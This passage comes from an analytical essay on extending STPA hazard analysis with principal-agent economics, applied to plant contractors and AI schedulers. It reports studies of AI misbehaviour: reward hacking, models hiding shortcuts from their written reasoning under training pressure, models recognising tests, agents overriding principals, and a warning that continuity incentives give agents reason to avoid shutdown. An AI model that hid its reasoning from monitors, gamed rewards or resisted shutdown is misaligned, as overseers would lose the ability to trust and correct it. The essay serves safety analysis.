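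The method's weakness is that it covers only the objectives the analyst lists. Even if three listed objectives all lead to the overhaul, a fourth that nobody listed might not. Adding candidates makes the result safer but more restrictive, and an analyst who allows for every possible objective will leave the scheduler no freedom. That may be right for relief valves, but for filters, where a bad decision loses an afternoon's production, the plant would lose most of the benefit it bought the system for.

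### Worst cases and expected payoffs

STPA analysts have good reason to object to the incentive constraint, because it relies on probabilities, which STPA deliberately avoids. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that standard probabilistic risk assessment rests on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), a thesis on the risk matrix that the US Department of Defense uses, finds that people who rate hazards by number tend to overlook those they can't quantify, and that these hazards may not come to light until something goes wrong.

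The two approaches conflict here. On a strict worst-case view, the contractor will skip the valve inspection whatever the plant pays, so no bonus counts as a safeguard. On the economic view, a good enough bonus solves the problem. An analyst who fully accepted the economic view might delete the skipped inspection from the list because the incentive constraint holds, leaving no defence if the contractor had a bad month and skipped it anyway.

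To avoid this, the procedure can let the comparison of payoffs add a scenario or help to choose between safeguards, but never remove an unsafe control action. If the comparison suggests that the contractor will be careful, the analyst treats this as another assumption to record and check, as Leveson and Thomas ask.

The probabilities also have a different purpose from those in a risk assessment. The plant uses them to estimate how a person will respond to an audit, not to decide that a burst is unlikely enough to ignore. The analysis does need the chance of an accident if pay depends on accidents, which is one more reason to base pay on something else.

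Some plants could stop there and rely only on interlocks. Most can't physically prevent every dangerous action, so someone still has to decide how often to audit, and worst-case analysis alone can't determine that frequency.

The thesis's warning also applies to motives. An analyst can price an hour of labour but will struggle to price loyalty to a colleague or fear of looking foolish. The analyst should still record such motives in words and write the scenario, even if the motives are never quantified.

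### Guessed payoffs

The next objection, that the numbers are made up, is true of the contractor's case, and published methods don't avoid the problem either. Meng and colleagues took the fines in their Buncefield model from Chinese law, which they knew best, although the depot was in England. They took the accident probabilities from expert judgement and based several other values on assumptions and earlier literature.

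They were right to vary the figures, but the results show how fragile such a model can be. With their other figures unchanged, the supervisor in their formula never chooses full supervision if full protection costs the company about 362,500 yuan, but always chooses it if the cost is about 387,000 yuan. A difference of about 7% in one guessed cost therefore reverses the recommendation.

This happens because the model solves for the exact point at which both players are indifferent, and a small change in either direction alters the answer. An engineer would leave a margin, as the audit bonus of 15 does. With that bonus, the contractor is still better off working carefully even if hasty work passes up to 23% of audits, more than twice the assumed rate.

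For each payoff, the analyst can write down a plausible range instead of one number and check the constraint at the worst end, much as engineers do with the strength of steel. If the constraint fails there, the plant can increase the bonus, improve the audit or stop relying on incentives. If nobody can give a range, only the last option makes sense.

A written guess is also easier to challenge than an unstated one. A manager who says that a safety bonus "should be enough" has estimated the contractor's costs without noticing. If the manager writes down that estimate as $10,000, the contractor may well call it unrealistic, which would be useful to know.

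### Motives and blame

Safety engineers' strongest objection will probably be that asking about motives brings back blame, which they have spent decades trying to get away from. Stringfellow notes that safety professionals have attributed 70 to 80% of aviation accidents to human error, and that the methods investigators use can make individuals look culpable. *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson's book on STAMP, has a section on the focus on determining blame.

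An analyst who looked only for selfish motives at Buncefield could overlook a problem caused by poor communication. The contractor never investigated a gauge that failed 14 times, perhaps to save money. But it also supplied the high-level switch without understanding the padlock, because the manufacturer hadn't told it enough. Paying the contractor differently would not have fixed that, and an investigation that stopped at its motives would have left the padlock problem in place at the next depot.

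Agency theory puts less blame on the contractor than it can seem to. The calculation did not depend on the contractor's character, since anyone with the same costs and bonus would have gained by being hasty. The fault lies in a contract that made haste more profitable than care. Stringfellow's hazard analysis aims to find designs that resist pressures towards higher risk, and a contract that makes careful work more profitable is such a design.

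That defence fails for hidden types. Asking which contractors are conscientious means judging people, and somebody may lose a job if the analysis leads to a requirement to choose a different controller. The judgement may also be wrong, as it would be for the contractor who stopped taking care only because of a bonus for output. The plant should therefore correct the payoffs before deciding it has the wrong contractor.

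People may also stop talking to an analyst who is listing their private interests, and an analysis that frightens operators will lose more information than it gains. It helps to do the work before an accident, when nobody is looking for someone to blame, and to write the scenarios about roles instead of named people. The analyst should fill in the same record for managers and owners, whose interests are often larger. Asking "What makes this test hard to do properly?" is also likely to get a better answer than asking "Why would you skip it?"

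### Testing the addition

Whether agency analysis is worth adding to STPA is an empirical question. Thomas notes that a more structured STPA has more rules and takes longer to teach, though it may not take longer to carry out. Agency analysis would add still more rules and teaching time. An analyst could limit it to controllers who have some real discretion, but a large plant has many such controllers.

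The evidence for existing methods is weaker than it should be on this point. Thomas's trials found overlooked scenarios every time, but a second look at any complicated system might do the same, whatever the method. Meng and colleagues checked their conclusions against the official Buncefield investigation, but they had built their model from the same accident, so agreement was a weak test.

A better trial would give two groups of analysts the same system, training time and working hours. Both groups would use Thomas's four classes and Harrington's patterns for misaligned goals, and one would also use the agency steps. Judges who didn't know which group had written a scenario would then decide whether it was plausible and whether it called for a safeguard that the other group had missed. The second criterion matters because it is easy to produce a longer list of scenarios. The judges should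 also count what the agency group left out, since analysts who spend time on the contractor's motives have less time for the padlock.

The strongest result would come from systems whose history the analysts don't know. If the agency group more often described the incentive problems that investigators later documented, without missing more of the other causes, adding agency analysis would be justified. If the group using only Harrington's patterns found the same scenarios, the economics would at most help analysts choose between safeguards, and testing that use would require a different trial.

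In that trial, a company with many similar sites could offer different audit bonuses on valves whose failure would spill nothing worse than water. It could then secretly recheck every valve to compare the contractors' behaviour with the model's predictions. Under the model, a contractor whose careful work costs 10 would start working carefully when the bonus reaches 12.5. Contractors' costs vary, so careful work should become gradually more common as the bonus rises through the range around 12.5. If it were just as common at a bonus of 5 as at 20, the contractors would be responding to something that the incentive constraint leaves out.

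## Whether an AI system can be analysed as an economic agent

A company could offer its contractors different audit bonuses and see whether larger bonuses produce more careful work. It couldn't easily repeat the trial with an AI scheduler, because nobody pays the scheduler. The scheduler example still scored every action under each possible objective, as if the system had something to gain. Whether that makes sense depends on what "payoff" means for an AI system.

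### Three meanings of payoff

Bergemann and colleagues describe two ways to understand an AI system's preferences. The literal preferences are the rewards, or scores, that developers give the system's outputs during training. The term can also be a figure of speech, a compact description of how the system chooses that makes no claim about what happens inside it. Many people who worry about AI mean something stronger, that the system has a goal in the sense that something inside it represents an outcome and steers its actions towards that outcome.

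| Payoff | In the scheduler | How an analyst could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Points lost for each overdue order during training | Ask the developers |
| Summary of choices | A ranking of actions that fits its past schedules | Observe what it chooses |
| Real goal | The outcome that its internal workings steer towards | Block its usual methods and see whether it finds others |

The training reward is the easiest to look up, but it differs from a bonus, which a contractor wants and works to get. A training reward changes the system itself, making outputs that scored well more likely. After training ends, the scheduler may run for years without anybody scoring its schedules.

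Even during training, a model doesn't simply learn to choose whatever scores best. In a common method, developers reward good answers but also penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which helps to keep its language fluent. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, analyse this as a game in which the developer sets the reward and the model responds. The response is

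new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. In their example, a model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the first at 1 and the second at 2. If the developer uses those values as the reward and sets β to 1, the new model gives the neutral answer only 23% of the time. Rewards of 0 and 3 would raise that to 69%.

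In this example, the developer needs a reward difference of about 6.8 to get the neutral answer 99% of the time, whereas any advantage for that answer would have been enough under the incentive constraint. A scheduler that postponed most overhauls before training could likewise keep postponing many afterwards, even though doing them now would earn a higher reward.

Economists more often use the second meaning. If a person's choices are consistent enough, an economist can describe the choices as maximising a utility function, regardless of how the person actually makes them. No such function would fit a scheduler that chose overhauling over waiting, waiting over moving the date, and moving the date over overhauling. Bergemann and colleagues expect commercial pressure to make AI systems more consistent. They add that a system's preferences usually depend on its instructions, so a ranking that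 fits one set of instructions may not fit another.

The combined method needs only this second meaning, because it compares payoffs to predict a choice. But the prediction has to hold under the conditions that a safeguard would create. A ranking based on weeks when the manager checked every schedule may not predict the system's choices in weeks when nobody checks. Analysts can still draw candidate objectives from the training reward. A real goal matters most when the system could do something the analyst has never seen it do, because past choices are then a poor guide to what it will do.

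### The case for treating AI as a component

A safety engineer may object to analysing an AI system as an economic agent because it is software that turns inputs into outputs, like a brake computer, and engineers don't analyse what a brake computer wants. On this view, if the scheduler postpones an urgent overhaul, its control algorithm is inadequate and its developers should fix it, just as the Mars Polar Lander's developers should have fixed its requirements.

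There are good reasons to take this view. Talk of an AI system's motives can shift responsibility from the developers to the machine. It can also lead an analyst to think about what to offer the system when the plant could restrict it instead. Even some researchers who use economic models avoid attributing motives to AI systems. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) models an AI agent as an employee with pay, authority and performance reviews, but doesn't claim that the agent has needs, feelings or a subjective utility function. Su adds that readers who dislike even this reading can treat every result as a statement about the control loop of the software that runs the agent.

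Both views support the same first safeguards for the scheduler, forbidding it to move dates and adding a lock, but they differ on what to expect next. If moving dates was only a faulty pattern, blocking it should leave an ordinary late overhaul. If the system acts to keep the number of overdue orders low, it may do so in another way, such as classifying the sticking valve as healthy.

An engineer can test whether an AI system behaves like an economic agent by blocking its routes to a result one at a time in a simulator. A system that keeps finding new routes to the same result is easier to predict from its goal than from a list of its faults. One that keeps trying the blocked route, or stops, looks more like a faulty component. The analyst can write a scenario that treats the system as an agent before running this test, because a worst-case method only requires the scenario to be plausible.

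### How software differs from a contractor

The contractor could refuse the job, so the plant had to offer at least as much as the contractor's best alternative. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, expect AI systems to work for people by default instead of for a wage. In that case the participation constraint no longer applies, but the incentive constraint does, because a system that can't quit may still have a choice between a safe action and an unsafe one. Carlier and Davidson suggest replacing the wage in the models with another resource the system can use, such as computing power. The system's agency rent would then be the extra computing power it could use for its own purposes.

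Rewards also cost the developer little or nothing, and Bergemann and colleagues treat them as free and unlimited. When the plant could observe only quiet quarters, it had to pay a contractor a $50,000 bonus to make careful work worthwhile, and most of that was rent. With points instead of dollars, the rent would cost nothing, and in theory even this weak evidence of careful work would be good enough.

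In practice, large rewards also increase the gain from concealment, just as the larger bonus gave the contractor more reason to hide incidents. Wang and colleagues cap the reward partly to limit reward hacking, in which a model scores well with output that is actually worse. A contractor can read the contract and work out what a rare accident would cost, but a system in training learns from the rewards it receives. If a burst happens once in a thousand quarters of hasty work, the developer might have to simulate thousands of quarters before the penalty had much effect.

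A plant can't rewrite a contractor's goals, but developers try to do this with AI systems. One reader of Carlier and Davidson's post suggested treating the system's motivation as the contract, which would then need no court to enforce it. The reader thought people would probably delegate to AI by setting its motivation rather than by drafting legal contracts. Setting it perfectly would leave no conflict to manage, but developers shape a system's goals using measurements as imperfect as those a plant uses to set a bonus. A plant can correct a badly designed bonus by changing the contract, whereas a training mistake stays in the system at every site that uses it.

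Developers can also copy an AI system. Carlier and Davidson think this could increase competition between AI agents and so reduce their rents. Competition helps less with a divergent objective, because a plant that replaces its scheduler with a copy gets the same objective again.

Using copies of the same AI system also weakens double checks. Su proves that when several independent checks look for false claims, the share of claims that are false and go undetected is no higher than the product of the checks' miss rates. Two independent auditors who each miss one failure in ten would together miss one in a hundred, but two copies of an AI auditor with the same blind spots would still miss one in ten. But copying makes testing much easier. The plant can run a copy of the scheduler through a thousand simulated weeks, whereas a contractor would not agree to such a test.

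*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* identifies three reasons why a supervising AI agent may know less than the agents it supervises. Each agent can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so the supervisor doesn't see everything its subordinates have read. The numbers that determine a model's behaviour are readable but very hard to interpret. The supervisor may also see only an explanation written after the decision, not the reasoning that led to it. The first and third gaps are partly design choices, since the designers decide what to log and pass to the supervisor. An STPA analyst would treat these two gaps as missing feedback.

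The threat of losing future work helps to keep a contractor careful. An AI agent that starts afresh with each task faces no such threat. Su shows in a model that memory, a continuing identity and a record of past performance can give an agent a similar incentive when verification is weak. Su also warns that anything that makes continued operation valuable to an agent gives it a reason to avoid being shut down. Plant operators would not mind a contractor who wanted to keep the contract, but they might reasonably prefer an AI scheduler that keeps no memory of earlier tasks.

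### Reward as an incomplete contract

The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare a badly specified reward to an incomplete contract, one that doesn't cover everything that might happen. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, and most work anyway because law and culture supply implied terms. The valve contract doesn't forbid the contractor to prop open a fire door while carrying tools, but the contractor knows not to, and a court would agree that the prohibition is implied.

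An AI system's reward has no support from surrounding norms unless somebody builds it in. The calendar assistant that told colleagues about a medical appointment had permission to move the meeting and send email. A human assistant would have understood without being told that the reason was private. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want researchers to build AI that can connect an incomplete contract to the norms around it, as people do.

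A language model trained on human writing has probably absorbed many of these norms, but it may not act on them. The calendar assistant might well have answered correctly if asked whether health information is private. The failure would then be a class 1 scenario, in which the assistant had the right information but took the wrong action, and telling it about privacy again might not help much. A check that stops emails containing health information would work whether the assistant lacked the norm or failed to act on it.

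STPA is also useful alongside reward design because, although nobody can write down every implied term, analysts can look for those whose absence would cause a loss and turn them into explicit constraints. The analogy with contracts is weakest after something has gone wrong. A court can decide what a contract meant and order the contractor to pay, but a similar decision about an AI system changes nothing unless the developers use it in further training or the operator changes what the system may do.

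### How large could agency rents become?

In 2019, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how people might gradually lose control to AI. Machine learning makes it easier to achieve what people can measure than what they want. For example, a police force might reduce complaints while giving the public a false sense of security. Some systems might also start seeking influence for themselves, and people might eventually be unable to regain control.

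The economist Robin Hanson read this as a prediction of enormous agency rents. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), he argues that losses from delegation plausibly grow roughly in line with the value of what people delegate, so more capable agents should take more but also deliver more. Economists typically assume perfectly rational agents and still find only modest rents. In Hanson's example, a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers would not obviously be worse off if every candidate were cleverer. He says that anyone who thinks AI is radically different should have to show why.

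In the comments on the post, Christiano replied that these models also assume a perfectly rational principal. He expected costs like those of hidden information once the agent can work out things that the principal can't. In his revised example, the young monarch suffers when a neighbouring kingdom gets cleverer advisers, because keeping up means deferring more and more to advisers at home. Hanson answered that only certain kinds of information, such as information about effort and ability, cause agency problems, and that cleverer agents don't necessarily have more of that information.

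The plant's audit shows how both could be right. Careful work cost the contractor $10,000, and hasty work passed one audit in ten. Greater ability could make careful work cheaper, but it could also help hasty work pass more often. The table gives the agency rent per quarter when careful work passes nine audits in ten.

| Hasty work passes | Rent if care costs $10,000 | Rent if care costs $1,000 |
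|---|---|---|
| 10% of audits | $1,250 | $125 |
| 50% of audits | $12,500 | $1,250 |
| 80% of audits | $80,000 | $8,000 |

An agent that could do careful work for a tenth of the cost would earn a tenth of the rent, as long as its careless work remained as easy to detect. If its careless work passed 80% of audits, the rent would be more than six times the original, even at that lower cost. At 90%, no bonus would induce careful work. Which effect is stronger for AI can't be determined from the general models, because it depends on how well auditors can still detect careless work as AI systems become more capable.

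Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario doesn't require unusually high rents. Ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively rich, so people might lose influence even while becoming richer in absolute terms. He compared this to the rise of China, which in his view makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. Principal-agent models can estimate the rent but not what the agent that receives it later does with it. Carlier and Davidson note that a system its operators switch off after every task would have trouble saving anything. Christiano's argument therefore applies better to the long-running AI agents that Su describes, which have their own accounts and memory.

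They also searched extensively for models in which the agent reasons better than the principal, and spoke with several contract theorists, but found only two papers. One reader objected that they hadn't described how they searched, which matters when the main finding is that something is missing. But their explanation for the shortage is plausible. Economists usually study firms that deal with less sophisticated customers or workers, so they tend to model the firm, as principal, as the better reasoner.

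Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. The accidents that some AI researchers fear most involve an action nobody thought of. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that it is easy to write a model in which the principal is unaware of some actions. For example, a principal who rewards lower carbon dioxide levels, without knowing that one way to lower them would kill everyone, may end up rewarding the agent for using that method. Garrett thought economists seldom write such models because the conclusion follows immediately from the assumption.

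Hanson was not persuaded, saying that theory in any field could be criticised for brittle models and restrictive assumptions, and that supply and demand is useful even though its conclusions follow quickly. This is a fair defence of building new models with less capable principals. But the existing models mostly leave this case out, so they are not evidence that rents will stay modest.

In the combined method, a system more capable than the analyst may find options that the STPA prompts miss. Limiting the permitted actions requires less foresight, but still some. Carlier and Davidson point out that the delegation models assume the principal can enforce these limits. Engineers would have to determine whether the scheduler could bypass the lock on the vessel, because economic analysis can't establish this.

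### Do AI agents respond to incentives?

A later comment on Hanson's post mentioned an early experiment. In 2023, Phelps and Ranson gave agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task with a conflict between the agent and its principal. Both models overrode their principal's objectives. An economist would expect an agent to take advantage of knowing more than its principal. GPT-3.5 responded to such differences in information with more nuance, while the newer GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training.

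This looks more like a conflict between two principals, the developer who trained the model and the customer who wanted something bought, than like self-interest. Both models are now very old, so the experiment is mainly useful for showing that disobedience alone isn't evidence of a selfish goal.

Su ran a more recent test with two models and 60 tasks, such as finding a 90-minute slot in several calendars or planning seven tasks that depend on one another. Half of the 240 runs used a neutral prompt, and the rest used a persuasive prompt that told the model its bonus and continued employment depended on success. Su also compared two ways of allocating resources. In the fixed arrangement, a small model had one attempt at each task. In the other, a larger model that was allowed to reason at greater length handled the valuable tasks, and every task got an outside check and a second attempt if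 the first failed.

| Prompt | Resources | Tasks solved | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Fixed | 90% | 1 |
| Persuasive | Fixed | 87% | 1.1 |
| Neutral | Reallocated | 100% | 4.8 |
| Persuasive | Reallocated | 100% | 4.5 |

The persuasive prompt had no detectable effect (p = 0.62). With a neutral prompt, extra resources raised success on the calendar tasks, the hardest group, from 60% to 100%. Su had argued beforehand that a promise in a prompt is not a real incentive, because it changes neither what the agent can do nor what it gets, and that it could work only by changing what the agent believes.

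The experiment weakly supports that argument. Three of the four task groups were so easy that they left little room for improvement, which left 15 calendar tasks to show any effect. Su also acknowledges that nobody can pay a language model, so the test didn't include a real bonus.

The gain from extra resources also does not show that the AI agents responded to incentives. Giving a task to a larger model is like hiring a better contractor, and a second attempt after a failed check would help even a system with no goals. The structure around the models best explains this result. The models falsely claimed success only once in 240 runs, so there was hardly any dishonesty for a divergent goal to explain. Su cautions that agents might behave differently in longer tasks where they control their own reporting.

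### When developers penalise written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives their developers a feedback channel into the controller's decision-making. A contract that pays more when fewer faults are reported can ruin such a channel. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes something similar in training.

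Google looked back at a small training run, not part of any production model, that had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

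If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The training would then have made the reasoning look much better while the behaviour got worse.

The likelihood ratio measures how much information the developers lost. Assuming that honest solutions never come with talk of a shortcut, reasoning that didn't mention one was about 8.9 times as likely after honest work as after a shortcut when the run began. This made it about as informative as the plant's audit. By the end of the run, the ratio had fallen to 2.7.

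Poor measurement explains this result best. In a comparable run where the pressure could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the change. This could happen without the model wishing to deceive anyone, because training made well-scored outputs more likely, and outputs that took a shortcut without mentioning it scored well. The incentive constraint predicts the same direction of change, since leaving shortcuts unmentioned now scored better, but improving the model's motives would not be the obvious remedy. The developers can stop scoring the reasoning and find another way to detect shortcuts.

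A divergent goal could still develop later. A model that has learned not to mention shortcuts in its reasoning might go on omitting them in deployment, where no one scores it. An analyst would then have to treat concealment as one of the model's options, whether it began as a goal or as a side effect of the scoring.

### Different models in the same tests

Different models behave differently in the same test, so the measurements and the surroundings don't explain everything. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controls what it writes in its reasoning better than any other current model, and even weaker Google models do this better than OpenAI's. People discovered this ability in Gemini 3.1 Pro only after its release, because the test for it didn't exist yet.

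In economic terms these models are different types, and a plant that bought one before the test existed would have chosen without knowing which type each model was. The ability matters to an analyst because a model that can control its written reasoning may also be able to leave a shortcut out of it, though the scores don't show that any model does so.

Counting a model's shortcuts wouldn't show why it takes them. A model may cheat because cheating serves a goal it has, or because its training rewarded shortcuts that nobody noticed. Testers could distinguish these explanations by varying what cheating achieves and how likely the model is to be caught. A model pursuing a goal should stop cheating when it no longer helps and cheat more when nobody is watching, while a model cheating out of habit would change less. A model might also cheat rarely because it recognises the test, so a buyer with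 a dangerous process should keep its locks and audits even after choosing the model that cheats least.

### Teams of AI agents

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* bases its argument on two conditions, hidden information and conflicting goals. It treats hidden information as harmless if every AI agent has the right goal and reports truthfully. Its evidence of conflicting goals comes largely from simulations, including some in which a model learned that its operators were about to replace it. Its worked example, though, is a gold miner who needs a bonus to work hard because the effort is unpleasant. The example gives no reason to think that an AI agent has a similar aversion to checking a colleague's work.

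*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) studied why teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, diffusion of responsibility explained much of the gap. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Group chats and criticism between agents did not reliably help.

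How the work was assigned explains the neglect better than the economic account does. In that account, each agent avoids effort by leaving the checking to the others, like the second auditor who trusts a colleague to find the stuck valve. A new title wouldn't reduce that auditor's effort or increase the reward, so if avoiding effort had been the main cause, naming a safety lead should have changed little. Instead, the agents seem to have been ready to do the checking once it was clearly somebody's job.

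An STPA analyst could find an unclear assignment of responsibility by asking which controller is responsible for each safety constraint, without any theory of what the agents want. The combined method should rule out unclear assignment before it adds a scenario about motives. If a plant instead rewarded every agent for each problem it found, it would probably get more reports, including duplicates and trivial ones, and might still have no agent in charge of stopping the work.
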